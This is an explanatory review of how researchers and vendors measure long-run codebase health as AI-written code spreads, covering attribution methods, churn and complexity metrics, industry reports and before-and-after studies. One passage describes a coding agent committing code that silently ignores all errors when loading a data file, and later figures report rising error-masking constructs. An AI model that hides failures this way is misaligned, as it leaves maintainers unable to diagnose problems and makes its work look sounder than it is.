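# Measuring long-run codebase health as AI-generated code accumulates

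## What codebase health means and how AI-written code is identified

Codebase health is how easily and safely people can keep changing a piece of software. Researchers have become newly interested in measuring it because language models now write a large share of new code, and the harm from a poor change often appears months after a team accepts it. To find out whether AI-written code harms a codebase, a researcher needs a measure of health and a way to tell which code an AI wrote. Both have errors large enough to change a study's result.

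### Repositories, pull requests and coding agents

A codebase is the full source code of a program. Teams keep it in a repository, which stores the current files and a record of every earlier version. Developers add to that record in commits, which are saved sets of edits, each with an author, a date and a short message. Most teams do not let anyone edit the shared version directly. A developer works on a branch, which is a separate line of commits, and then opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that colleagues can review. If they accept it, someone merges the changes into the main codebase. Some teams "squash" a pull request as they merge it, replacing its commits with a single new one, which can delete the record of who wrote what.

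Language models were first used in this process as editor assistants that suggest the next few lines. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, describe a coding agent as a language model running in a loop with access to tools. A program sends the model a task, and the model replies with a request, such as to search the files, edit one of them or run the tests. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again, until a reply marks the task as finished. Many agents can then commit the change or open a pull request by themselves. The term AI-written code covers the output of both assistants and agents. Agent code is the subset whose records attribute it to a coding agent.

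Most of a program's cost comes after it is first written, as developers fix bugs, adapt to changes in the libraries it depends on, and add features that users request. In an analysis by the software engineer Barry Boehm, maintenance made up around 70% of total software cost. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) cite this analysis in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* as their reason for studying code after it is merged. The 70% figure assumes that humans write the code. If agents cut the cost of the first version by two thirds and changed nothing else, the total cost would fall from 100 units to 80, and maintenance would make up 70 of those, or about 88%.

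### Health and the measures that stand in for it

Tests check that a program currently behaves as expected on the inputs someone thought to try. A change can pass them all and still leave the codebase in worse condition. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ArchiveBox, a web-archiving program. The agent Claude Code committed code that ignores every error raised while loading a data file. If the file is damaged, the program keeps running, but a developer investigating the missing data has no error message to start from.

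The most direct way to measure health is to have people make later changes and record how long the changes take and how much they break. That is slow and expensive, so most studies use proxies that a computer can extract from a repository.

Churn is the share of new lines that someone rewrites or deletes within a short period, often two weeks:

churn = new lines rewritten or deleted within the period ÷ all new lines

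Suppose a team merges 1,000 new lines and rewrites 60 of them within two weeks. Churn is 60 ÷ 1,000, or 6%. This percentage doesn't show why the lines were rewritten. They may have contained a bug, or the team may have improved a feature after watching people use it. In the data of Rahman and colleagues, 18.8% of content modifications changed only whitespace. At that rate, about 11 of the 60 rewrites would be cosmetic, and excluding them would lower churn to 4.9%. Researchers also use "churn" for other quantities, such as the number of follow-up commits to a pull request's most-changed file within 90 days, relative to the size of the pull request. Low churn is also ambiguous, since people leave a line alone both when it works and when they are afraid to change it.

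Duplication is code that repeats other code in the same codebase. It is usually measured as duplicated-line density, the share of all lines that are in repeated blocks, and analysis tools ignore repeats below a minimum length. A bug in one copy probably needs fixing in every copy, and this work can grow even when the density doesn't. For example, if a codebase grows from 10,000 to 20,000 lines and its duplicated lines grow from 200 to 400, the density stays at 2%. Text matching also tends to miss functions that do the same job with different code, and an agent that didn't find an existing function might well write this kind of duplicate.

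Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function. For a function with N steps joined by E possible jumps, the count is E − N + 2. In simple cases this equals the number of decision points, such as "if" statements and loops, plus one, so a function with three "if" statements scores 4. *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler approximation that doesn't require mapping the steps and jumps. Its score is one plus the number of control-flow keywords plus half the number of logical operators such as "and" and "or".

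Cyclomatic complexity does not account for nesting, which is much of what makes code hard to follow. Cognitive complexity adds a point for each break in the straight-line flow and another for every level of nesting around that break. Three "if" statements in a row score 3, while three nested inside one another score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, although the cyclomatic score is 4 in both cases. A plain switch statement with twenty cases has a cyclomatic score of about 21 but a cognitive score of 1. Both measures are calculated one function at a time, so they miss complexity spread across many small functions. Repository totals also rise whenever a team adds code, whatever its quality. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) tracks the cognitive complexity of whole repositories and therefore adjusts for lines of code.

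Static-analysis tools inspect code without running it and warn about every match to a rule, such as an unused variable. Many of the rules target "code smells", patterns that don't immediately break code but make it harder to understand and change. The simplest measure is a count of warnings, often per thousand lines. To identify which warnings a commit introduced, Liu and colleagues ran the same tools on each file just before and just after the commit and matched the two lists, allowing for warnings that had only moved to a new line number. They counted a warning as introduced only if it was new and on a line the commit had changed. Two of the researchers inspected 99 of these warnings by hand and found that 85.9% were real issues. The tools only find problems that someone has written a rule for, so they don't flag a cleanly written function that computes the wrong tax rate.

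Defect rate is the number of known bugs per thousand lines of code, so 30 bugs in 60,000 lines give a rate of 0.5. Because the rate counts only known bugs, a program that few people use or test will seem to have few bugs. Wordy code also lowers the rate by adding lines. The labels on bug reports are unreliable too. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people had misclassified a third of bug reports.

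Technical debt refers to shortcuts that save time now but make later changes harder. The principal is the work of repairing the shortcut, and the interest is the extra effort that every later change requires until someone repairs it. Analysis platforms estimate the principal by assigning each warning a typical repair time and adding these up, so 100 warnings at ten minutes each make about 17 hours of debt. This sum leaves out the interest, which depends on how often the code needs to change, so a badly written file that nobody changes adds little interest. It also leaves out shortcuts in a program's overall design, which few warning rules cover.

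### Four ways to identify AI-written code

All these measures apply to both human and AI-written code. To compare the two, a researcher must first tell them apart, which is called attribution. Precision and recall measure how accurate an attribution method is. Precision is the share of items labelled AI that are AI-written, and recall is the share of all AI-written items that the method finds.

Commit records are the most common source for identifying AI-written code. Many agents sign their work, either as the author of a commit or in a "Co-authored-by" trailer, a line at the end of the commit message that credits a second author. These signatures are nearly always right. Liu and colleagues confirmed all 99 of the attributed commits they could check, and *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports 500 correct out of 500. But those checks compare the label with the visible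 record, which can itself be wrong. TechRadar reported that in 2026 Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, began adding a Copilot trailer to commits by people who had not used Copilot. The Microsoft developer responsible conceded that the editor should not have tagged commits made without AI, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft caught sneaking "Co-Authored-by Copilot" into VS Code commits*, and the company reversed the change in version 1.119. A trailer also doesn't show how much of the commit the tool wrote.

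Recall is the larger problem. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, point out that Claude Code lets users replace its signature with any text and that Cursor lets them turn its trailer off. Robbes and colleagues found instruction files that forbid the agent from ever signing, and they estimate that more than 40% of projects with some trace of an agent have none in their commits. Social pressure also contributes to missing attribution. In the 14,300 commits studied in *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025), most developers acknowledged AI tools in some way, but very few credited them with writing code. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) found that AI use grew faster than explicit attribution across three cohorts of one university course, so the gap may be widening.

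Some developers disclose AI use in code comments instead. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and worked out which function or file each one referred to. In their own manual check, 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files were identified correctly. The method can identify single functions, which commit records cannot, but it only covers developers who write such comments.

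Agent accounts and branch names are the second source. GitHub Copilot's agent and Devin open pull requests under their own accounts, and OpenAI's Codex usually works on branches whose names begin with "codex/". Agarwal and colleagues check branch prefixes first, then the account that opened the pull request, then the author of its first commit, and label whatever is left as human. Matching by account is very precise, but it misses work that developers produce by running an agent on their own machine and submit under their own name. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, combined several signals and found 850,157 Claude Code commits in an October 2025 snapshot of public repositories. A search for Claude Code's account alone returned 28,154, or 3.3%. Pull-request labels are also coarse, since people often revise an agent's work before merging it. In one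 study of Claude Code that Horikawa and colleagues cite, 45.1% of merged pull requests had gone through further changes.

The third method is to look for configuration files. Agents read standing instructions from files with recognisable names, such as CLAUDE.md or .cursorrules. Such a file shows that somebody set the tool up, but not that the tool wrote anything. Khosravani and Mockus found visible Claude commits in 63.6% of projects with Claude configuration files. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026), which covers five tools, reports AI-co-authored commits in 3,392 of 4,738 configured repositories, or 72%. The remaining repositories may contain unsigned AI work or none. The absence of a configuration file also proves little, because Robbes and colleagues estimate that about 20% of projects with such files keep all of them out of the shared repository. The method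 is most useful for finding roughly when a project adopted a tool, though it cannot identify which lines the tool wrote. For tools that rarely sign their commits, configuration files may be the only evidence available.

The fourth method trains a classifier to guess from the code or the commit, without relying on disclosure. Its precision is low mainly because agent commits are rare. The best detector that Horikawa and colleagues tested on their full data found about half of the agent commits, with a precision of 0.332. Agents had signed 5.9% of the commits in that data. At those rates, in a batch of 1,000 commits, the detector would find about 29 of the 59 agent commits and wrongly flag about 59 human ones.

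Wang and colleagues tested their classifier on a balanced set, half AI-written and half human-written. It reached a precision of 0.716 and a recall of 0.722, which implies that it labels about 29% of human files as AI-written. They then applied it to the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories and reported AI shares between 25% and 45%, depending on the language. If the error rate carried over, the classifier would have estimated a share near 29% for a repository with no AI code. In two groups of languages, the estimated share peaked in the third quarter of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and then fell as AI tools were spreading. False positives are a more likely explanation for this pattern than a real decline in AI-written code.

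Classifiers also become less accurate over time and on code unlike their training data. Horikawa and colleagues found most of the signal in how agents describe their changes. The typical Claude Code commit message was 73 words long, compared with 10 for a human one. Among commits of similar size, a detector using only the code did little better than chance at identifying Claude Code. When they withheld Claude Code from training and set the threshold on other agents, their main detector caught 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. Ghaleb (2026), in *AgenTag*, likewise found that pull-request descriptions and commit messages carried nearly all the signal and code almost none. Published accuracy figures rarely reveal such failures because, as *AICD Bench* (2026) argues, most evaluations test a detector on the kind of code it was trained on. Error rates can also vary by programming language. In *From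 Tokens to Files* (2026), the highest false-alarm rate for a single language was about ten times the overall rate, so an apparent difference between languages could reflect detector errors rather than developers' behavior.

### Hidden AI code in the human group

Nearly every study defines human code as whatever is left after it has removed the visible AI code. Some of the remainder is AI-written too, and this contaminated baseline distorts the comparison in a predictable way. Let H be the true churn of human code, A the churn of AI-written code, and c the share of the "human" group that an AI in fact wrote. The churn that a researcher measures for the human group is then a mixture:

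measured human churn = (1 − c) × H + c × A

Subtracting this from A gives a measured gap of (1 − c) × (A − H), which is smaller than the true gap by the fraction c, whichever group is worse. If human code churns at 6% and AI-written code at 10%, the true gap is 4 points. If 40% of the code in the human group is really AI-written, the measured gap is 2.4 points, and a small study might well report no difference. Human code in the agent group also shrinks the measured gap. If a share d of the code labelled as agent code is really human, the measured gap becomes (1 − c − d) × (A − H).

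The size of c in practice is uncertain. Two studies have checked the human group in AIDev, a dataset of agent and human pull requests that much of this research relies on. Ghaleb found explicit AI markers in at least 5% of its 6,618 human pull requests. Rahman and colleagues reviewed a sample of 200 from their own selection of repositories and estimated that 5.5% had visible AI involvement that the dataset had missed (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 8.9%). At that level, the 4-point gap above shrinks only to 3.8. But both figures count only AI use that left a trace, and suggestions accepted in an editor leave none. In a 2025 industry survey quoted by Liu and colleagues, 84% of professional developers used AI coding tools or planned to. That percentage of developers can't be converted into a share of lines, but it suggests that 5% is a minimum.

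The pull toward zero also depends on hidden AI code behaving like visible AI code. Suppose that hidden code churns at 20%, perhaps because people who conceal AI use also review the code less. With c at 40%, the human group would then measure 11.6%, and the visible agent code at 10% would look better than human code. Rahman and colleagues tried nine combinations of contamination level and hidden-code behaviour, and none reversed the direction of their estimates. However, their highest contamination level was 8.9%, and the hidden code was not the worst of the three groups in any scenario.

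One remedy is to use older human code as the control, as Mao and colleagues do by taking code from before a repository's first visible AI commit, when the project was already mature. This reduces hidden AI use in the controls, but it means comparing code from different periods, and human commits have changed over time. In the repositories that Horikawa and colleagues studied, the median human commit grew from 16 changed lines in 2020–21 to 21 in 2025–26. Some of that growth may come from hidden AI code, but the amount is unknown.

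### Why visible agent code is not a random sample

Even if the human group contained no AI-written code, the agent code that researchers can identify would differ from the rest of AI-written code, because what they can identify depends on the tool, its settings and how a team merges. Khosravani and Mockus compared their count of commits with AIDev's count of pull requests. Codex had 814,522 pull requests but left traces in only 843 commits, because its work mostly arrives through squashed pull requests that erase the attribution. Claude Code had 850,157 commits and 5,137 pull requests. Over the same months, a search of pull requests alone would have missed 79% of the repositories in which Claude Code's commits were visible.

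Pull requests and direct commits also contain different kinds of work. Devin uses both, so the two routes can be compared with the tool held constant. Among its labelled changes, new features made up 45% of pull requests but 21% of direct commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of pull requests and 46% of direct commits. New features and bug fixes probably age differently whoever writes them, so a study that samples Devin's pull requests and one that samples its direct commits can reach different conclusions about its code even if both measure health correctly.

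## What industry change logs and surveys report

Companies that sell engineering analytics can partly avoid the attribution problem because they hold their customers' commit histories. They can measure everything a team commits, whether a person or an AI wrote it, and see how the totals change as AI use spreads. Two of these companies, GitClear and Faros AI, produced many of the most quoted figures on AI and code quality. Others come from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams.

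These sources cover thousands of developers, many in companies whose code academic researchers rarely see, and they can reveal large shifts in what teams commit. They can't show that AI caused a shift, because much else changed in the same years and because heavy AI users differ from other developers. GitClear and Faros also sell the measurement tools behind their figures, so they benefit commercially from alarming results.

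### More new code, less work on old code

GitClear started the debate in January 2024 with *Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, 2024), which found that churn had risen from 3.6% in 2021 to 5.5% in 2023 across 153 million changed lines. GitClear's 2025 report covered 211 million lines and, according to LeadDev, found an eightfold rise during 2024 in duplicated blocks of five or more lines.

The latest analysis, which GitClear ran with the software company GitKraken, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) gives these results:

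| Measure | What GitClear counts | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Runs of five or more consecutive meaningful lines that repeat | +81% |
| Moved code | Existing lines that a developer relocates to another file or function | −70% |
| Legacy edits | Changes that update or remove code last touched over 12 months earlier | −74% |
| Function calls | Calls to other functions in new commits | −35% |
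| Error masking | Density of constructs that can suppress errors | +47% |

LeadDev gives 2023 as the base year for legacy edits but calls the baseline for duplication and moved code "pre-AI". The data begin in 2023, so that is probably the base year for every row of the table. But developers were already using AI in 2023. Harding and Kloster assumed that Copilot's prevalence had reached 30% by then, and in their data moved code had already fallen from 24.8% of changes in 2021 to 16.9%. If the base year is 2023, the table leaves out that decline.

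Error masking is the newest of these measures. GitClear counts "rescue" or "catch" blocks, which run when an error occurs; safe-navigation operators, which return an empty value when data is missing; and stubbed methods, placeholders that do no real work. All of these have legitimate uses. A catch block that retries a failed network request is good engineering, yet it counts the same as the ArchiveBox change that hid every loading error. The 47% is therefore a rise in the constructs, and the share that conceals real problems is unknown. Bill Harding, GitClear's chief executive, told LeadDev that this ambiguity makes extra work for maintainers, who must work out which error handling someone added for a reason. Masking can also distort other measures of health, because a suppressed error produces no crash report and the number of known bugs may fall as the code gets worse.

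Harding and Kloster reported moved code as a share of all changed lines. That share can fall even if developers move as much code as before, because the total can grow. If a team moves 250 of 1,000 changed lines one year and 250 of 2,500 the next, its share drops from 25% to 10%. GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* reports a fall of about that size, from 25% of changes in 2021 to under 10%. Legacy edits also depend on the age of the code. A company founded six months ago has no year-old code to edit, so a sample with more young companies would have fewer such edits even if nobody worked differently.

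AI-assisted commits also seem too few to explain the whole change. LeadDev puts them at a quarter of all commits. If that quarter moved no code, the rest kept moving it at the old rate, and all commits were the same size, the overall rate would fall by 25%, not 70%. To produce the full drop alone, AI-assisted commits would have to be about seven times as large as the rest. Unlabelled AI use could account for some of the difference, but human developers may also have changed their habits, or GitClear's mix of customers may have shifted.

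The duplication figures are hard to reconcile. If duplicated blocks rose eightfold during 2024 and stood only 81% above their base in 2026, most of the increase disappeared, or GitClear changed its sample or counting method. Studies that compare matched repositories find much smaller effects on duplication. Harding told LeadDev it was encouraging that duplication "didn't increase as much and churn only somewhat", which suggests that both may be levelling off. He was more surprised by how little attention developers now give to old code.

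### Developers who use AI heavily

In January 2026, some months before the analysis of 623 million changes, GitClear published *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026), which compares developers by how much they used AI. The study drew usage records directly from Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code and compared them with 2,172 developer-weeks of work at commercial teams between September and December 2025. It measured output mainly by "Diff Delta", GitClear's own score for durable, substantive code change. The last row of the table divides churn by Diff Delta.

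| Per developer per week | Non-users | Regular users | Power users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff Delta | 221 | 938 | 3,084 |
| Commits | 4.3 | 22.5 | 61 |
| Churned lines | 9 | 87 | 173 |
| Churned lines per 1,000 Diff Delta | 41 | 93 | 56 |

Regular AI users produced about four times as much durable code as non-users and about nine times as much churn. Harding argues that most of the output gap comes from who uses AI. Senior engineers often adopt new tools early, and they already commit more and go through less review. Start-ups adopt AI faster than large companies, and the median start-up developer produces 89% more durable code than the median developer at a large enterprise. Timing also contributes to the gap, because people use AI more in weeks when they have no meetings and are building something new.

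To separate AI's effect from differences between developers, Harding compared developers' output with their own in the same week a year earlier. Regular users' output had grown by about 25%, but they produced 4.2 times as much as non-users. Even if AI caused all of that growth, a gap of about 3.4-fold (4.2 ÷ 1.25) would remain. The 25% is also an uncertain estimate of AI's effect, since developers gain experience in a year and some were already using AI in 2024. The ninefold churn figure comes from the cruder comparison between users and non-users, so it is affected by the same confounders.

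The churn multiple is also a figure per developer, and people who write more code have more code to rewrite. Harding divides the multiple, which he gives as 9.4, by the 4.2-fold difference in output and gets 2.2. That is closer to a rate but still isn't churn as a share of new lines. If a non-user writes 300 lines a week and soon rewrites 9 of them, churn is 3%. A regular user who writes 4.2 times as many lines and rewrites 87 has a churn of 6.9%. If the regular user instead writes 2,900 lines and rewrites 87, churn is 3% again. Harding's output measures aren't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth, because they combine durable change, commits, pull requests and test code, and AI users may write more lines to do the same work.

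Another reason for caution is that the power users, who used AI the most, churned fewer lines per unit of durable code than regular users did. Their group is small, so the difference may be due to chance, but one wouldn't expect it if each extra hour of AI use added a fixed amount of rework.

### DORA's surveys of delivery instability

Churn and duplication are weak evidence of whether the software works for its users. DORA comes closer to measuring this by surveying people about their AI use and their team's software delivery, then estimating how the two vary together. One of its measures of instability is the change failure rate, the percentage of changes that degrade the service once they reach users.

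DORA's *Impact of Generative AI in Software Development* (2025) uses the 2024 survey to estimate how outcomes would change if AI adoption increased by 25%. According to TechTarget, it estimates that delivery stability would fall by 7.2% and throughput, the volume and speed of changes a team delivers, would fall by 1.5%.

The 2025 survey drew nearly 5,000 responses (Harvey and DeBellis, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, 2025). This time higher AI adoption went with higher throughput, but still with more instability. The size of the effect can't be compared directly with 2024, because Google's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) uses standardised effects, which measure a change against the usual spread of answers. GitClear lists the effect on instability as 0.1, second only to the effect on individual effectiveness at 0.17. This is small for any one team, since it would move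 a team in the middle of the range to about the 54th percentile for instability.

Respondents who used more AI also reported better code quality, which seems to contradict GitClear's results. Both could be true, since a duplicated function may look fine to the person who accepts it and cause trouble only when someone has to change every copy. The surveys also don't establish cause, since a team under pressure to release quickly might both adopt more AI and break more things.

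Google's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) is a financial model that reuses the 2025 result, so it doesn't add a third year of evidence. In the sample calculator, Google assumes that the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, which InfoQ (2026) reports as a $344,000 loss from downtime. Google tells readers to replace such assumptions with their own numbers. It also expects the instability to be temporary, part of a dip in performance while teams adapt. Testing this expectation would require data on the same teams over several years.

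### Faros's records of bugs and incidents

Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) tracks the same teams over time, using about two years of data from the work-tracking, version-control and incident systems of 4,000 teams with 22,000 developers. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters of lowest AI use with the two of highest. This removes lasting differences between companies, which GitClear's comparison of developers leaves in. But AI use mostly grew over the period, so the low-use quarters usually came first, and a later reorganisation or better incident logging would look like an effect of AI. Faros also reported only metrics that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so readers can't see which ones stayed flat.

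Faros reports that bugs per developer were 54% higher in the high-use quarters and monthly incidents were 57.9% higher. Pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%, which matters for long-run health because nobody checked the design of those changes. The reported 242.7% increase in incidents per pull request doesn't fit well with the other figures. Merged pull requests per developer rose by only 16.2%, so if the number of developers stayed about the same, incidents per pull request should have risen by about 36%. Faros may have had data from different teams for each metric, and a few teams that began with almost no incidents can dominate an average of percentage changes. The bug figures are more consistent, since the same calculation gives a rise of about 33% in bugs per pull request and Faros reports 28.7%.

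Pull requests also grew by an average of 51.3% in lines changed. If that average applies to the same teams, bugs per changed line fell by about 15% even as bugs per pull request rose. Faros says it has not yet examined whether the increase in bugs and incidents persists after adjusting for pull-request size. The total number of bugs matters most to users, but the rate per line is more informative about the code itself, and here the total may have risen while the rate fell.

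Faros reports that churn rose 861%, but it defines churn differently from GitClear, as the number of lines deleted in a quarter divided by the number added, regardless of the deleted lines' age. Faros offers three explanations: developers are replacing AI-written code soon after accepting it, teams are using AI to replace old systems, or engineers are returning sooner to improve code they were never happy with. Its data can't distinguish between them. GitClear found a drop in edits to year-old code, which is evidence against the second explanation, although the two companies have different customers. An increase this large is also implausible for a typical team. In Harding and Kloster's 2023 data, developers deleted about one line for every two they added. A 9.6-fold rise from there would mean deleting almost five lines for each one added, and codebases would be shrinking rapidly. Teams that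 started with very few deletions probably account for much of the average increase.

Faros disputes DORA's view that strong engineering practices protect teams from AI's downsides. It found the same decline in its records of organisations that had performed well before AI. It also argues that surveys detect such problems late because developers feel more productive in the meantime. Both agree, however, that failures rise with AI use.

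Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* presents the company's results for two years side by side, with bugs per developer increasing by 9% in the first and 54% in the second. The two datasets differ in size, period and composition, and Faros warns against reading precise year-over-year trends into them.

Agents independently opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests in Faros's 2026 data. Many of the rest probably contained code that an agent wrote on a developer's machine, but a person decided to submit it. The figures therefore provide little evidence about what happens when agents submit changes by themselves.

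## Repositories before and after they adopt AI coding tools

Faros compared teams with their own earlier records, so anything else that changed over the same months could look like an effect of AI. Academic researchers reduce this problem by adding a comparison group of similar repositories that did not adopt the tool. They mostly study open-source projects, whose public history often shows roughly when they adopted it.

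### How difference-in-differences works

A difference-in-differences study measures how much an outcome changed among adopters and subtracts the change among similar non-adopters. In this invented example, the outcome is the number of static-analysis warnings in an average repository:

| | Before adoption | After adoption | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 200 | 290 | +90 |
| Similar non-adopters | 180 | 220 | +40 |
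| Difference between the changes | | | +50 |

The tool's estimated effect is 50 additional warnings. Adopters gained 90, but non-adopters gained 40 over the same period without the tool, so comparing adopters only with their own past would overstate the effect. Comparing the two groups only after adoption would also overstate it, because 20 of the 70 warnings separating them were there beforehand. Without the tool, adopters would have had about 240 warnings, so the estimated effect is a rise of 21%.

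The estimate depends on the parallel-trends assumption that adopters would also have gained 40 warnings without the tool. Nobody can observe this, and it would be false if, for example, teams tended to adopt the tool just as they began a large product expansion. Researchers therefore check whether warnings changed at similar rates in both groups in the months before adoption. Similar trends make the assumption more plausible but can't rule out an expansion that began in the same month as adoption.

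Matching also makes the assumption more plausible. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied the AI code editor Cursor. They estimated each repository's probability of adopting it from the repository's age and recent activity, including monthly figures for the previous six months. For each adopter, they then chose up to three non-adopters with similar probabilities and the same main programming language, which gave them 806 adopters and 1,380 controls. The adopters were still about six months younger on average and had about four times as many pull requests. The subtraction removes lasting differences in size, but it would not remove a difference in growth rate, and younger projects may grow faster.

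Repositories also adopt at different times, which researchers call staggered adoption. A project that adopts in March can serve as a control for one that adopted in January, but only until March. Older regression methods keep using projects as controls after they adopt. If the tool adds ten warnings a month to both projects, comparing their increases in April would suggest that it has no effect.

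He and colleagues avoid this with an estimator developed by the economists Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess. It first fits a model using only the months in which a repository had not adopted the tool. The model includes each repository's usual level, changes common to all repositories in a given month, and adjustments for factors such as code size. It then predicts what each adopter's later months would have looked like without the tool:

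effect = average of (actual outcome − predicted outcome without the tool)

### Output and debt after adoption

He and colleagues dated adoption from the first commit of a Cursor configuration file, which fell between January 2024 and March 2025, and followed the projects until August 2025. In the first month, adopters added roughly three to five times as many lines as predicted. The gain disappeared after two months, but warnings and cognitive complexity stayed high.

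Agarwal and colleagues applied the same method to coding agents, dating adoption from a repository's first agent pull request. They split adopters into 401 "agent-first" repositories, which showed no trace of AI editors, and 117 that had already used an AI editor, which this report calls editor-first. The table gives the average change after adoption in both studies. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

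| Outcome | Cursor adopters | Agent-first | Editor-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3%* | +36% | +3%* |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6%* |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | +19%* |
| Cognitive complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |
| Duplicated-line density | +7%* | +8%* | −1%* |
| Comment density | not reported | +4%* | +22% |

Agent-first projects kept more of their early gain than the Cursor adopters did. Their added lines more than tripled in the first month and were still 49% to 109% higher than predicted over the next six months. Editor-first projects had only a brief rise in commits, and by the sixth month they were adding about 61% fewer lines than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that these projects had already gained most of what AI could offer. They were also more popular and busier, so reviewing agents' work may have taken up more of the time saved.

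The gap in commits between the two groups is larger than chance would easily produce, but the standard errors for complexity are wide enough that 35% and 43% could easily reflect the same underlying effect. These results therefore don't show that agents do more harm in projects that already use AI editors.

Agarwal and colleagues also warn that adopters sometimes differed from their controls before adoption. In the editor-first group, complexity was already significantly raised two months before the first agent pull request. The agent can't have caused this unless developers had been using it without leaving a label. A more likely cause is the AI editor, whose effect may still have been building up when developers adopted the agent. The researchers consider the early differences too isolated to show that the groups were following different trends, but call them "concerning". The editor-first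 estimates also use only 73 controls.

The Cursor results have a different weakness, which is that they depend on the choice of estimator. He and colleagues repeated their analysis with an estimator by Callaway and Sant'Anna, which calculates the effect separately for each month's adopters and then averages the results. This gave 10% fewer warnings and 4% less complexity, neither statistically significant. He and colleagues point out that many monthly groups contain fewer than 100 repositories, which makes this estimator less precise. But imprecision doesn't seem to fully explain the difference, because the second estimator's 95% confidence interval for complexity, about −23% to +20%, excludes the main estimate of +42%.

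The main estimator also accounts for changes in factors such as code size after adoption, while the second uses only their values from before adoption. He and colleagues could not resolve the disagreement between the two, and they advise caution about the quality results. They found an increase in lines added with every estimator they tried, so the evidence for extra output is firmer than the evidence for extra debt. Agarwal and colleagues found similar results for complexity, but they used the same main estimator, so their results don't resolve the disagreement.

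One check does support a real effect on quality. He and colleagues separately analyzed projects where the people who had edited the Cursor files made at least 80% of the commits. Warnings and complexity rose more in those projects than in the full sample, as one would expect if Cursor were responsible.

The averages may also hide differences in how teams set up their agents. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divided the agent-first repositories by whether they had committed any AI configuration, such as coding rules for the agent to follow. Complexity rose by 53% in the repositories without configuration and by 27% in those with it. This is weak evidence that configuration limits the rise in complexity. Judging by the standard errors, the gap could be due to chance. Only 3.8% of the configured agent-first repositories had committed their first such file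 before the month they adopted an agent. Teams that write instructions may also review code more carefully or use better models. The paper presents the result as a hypothesis to test.

### Whether accumulated debt slows later work

If technical debt makes later changes harder, projects with more of it should go on to add less code. He and colleagues tested this with a second model, which predicts how many lines a project adds next month from its complexity this month. It also accounts for recent output, code size and whether the project uses Cursor.

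A burst of work can raise complexity and output together, which obscures the effect of complexity on output. The researchers therefore used complexity from two and three months earlier to isolate the part of current complexity that the current month's work could not have caused. This assumes that past complexity affects output only through current complexity. The assumption could fail if, for example, a project grew more complex as it neared completion and then slowed down because little work was left.

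In the model, debt slows projects down. The coefficients imply that doubling complexity reduces the lines added in the next month by about 39%, and doubling warnings by about 33%. (The paper's text gives 64.5% and 50.3%, which don't follow from its coefficients.) By the same coefficient, a 42% rise in complexity would reduce added lines by about 22%.

That is a substantial slowdown, but it isn't enough to explain why Cursor's early gains disappeared within two months. The researchers estimate that complexity would have to roughly quadruple to cancel the whole gain. They think many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. Output stayed higher in the months when people were still editing their Cursor configuration, which supports this explanation.

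Lines added are also an imperfect measure of how quickly a team works. A team that spends a month simplifying its code will add few lines, and that month would appear in the model as a slowdown caused by debt.

### Studies that use the date AI became available

Teams choose when to adopt a tool, and their reasons may also affect the quality of their code. Some researchers avoid this problem by measuring what happened when AI tools became available, whether or not a team used them. This dilutes the estimated effect, because many of the developers in such a study never used the tools.

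*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) uses the limited preview of GitHub Copilot that began in June 2021. The preview officially supported five languages, including Python and JavaScript, but not others such as Java and C++. The researchers compared 1,660 Microsoft-owned repositories written mainly in supported languages with 1,095 in unsupported ones. They chose Microsoft projects because its employees were likely to have early access.

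Repositories in supported languages added 17.7% more lines. Their pull requests needed 2.4% more rework, which the researchers measured as commits added after a pull request was first submitted. The effect grew over time, with monthly estimates between 4% and 10% in the last six months. Xu and colleagues treat rework as a sign of technical debt, but it happens before the merge, so it may equally show reviewers catching problems that would otherwise have become debt.

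Among the quarter of developers who had been most active before the preview, commits fell by 19% and reviews rose by 6.5%. The least active quarter made 43.5% more commits. The researchers conclude that Copilot helped newcomers produce more code and left experienced developers to check it.

The evidence for the extra reviewing is weak, since the 95% confidence interval for the 6.5% rise runs from about −1% to +14%. The fall in commits is statistically clearer but may be due to regression to the mean. People chosen for being unusually active in one year tend to be less active in the next, and unusually inactive people tend to become more active, so the same pattern would appear even if Copilot had no effect. Comparing each quarter of the developers with equally active developers in the unsupported languages would remove most of this problem. The paper describes separate estimates for each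 quarter, but its equation doesn't show that the control developers were divided in the same way.

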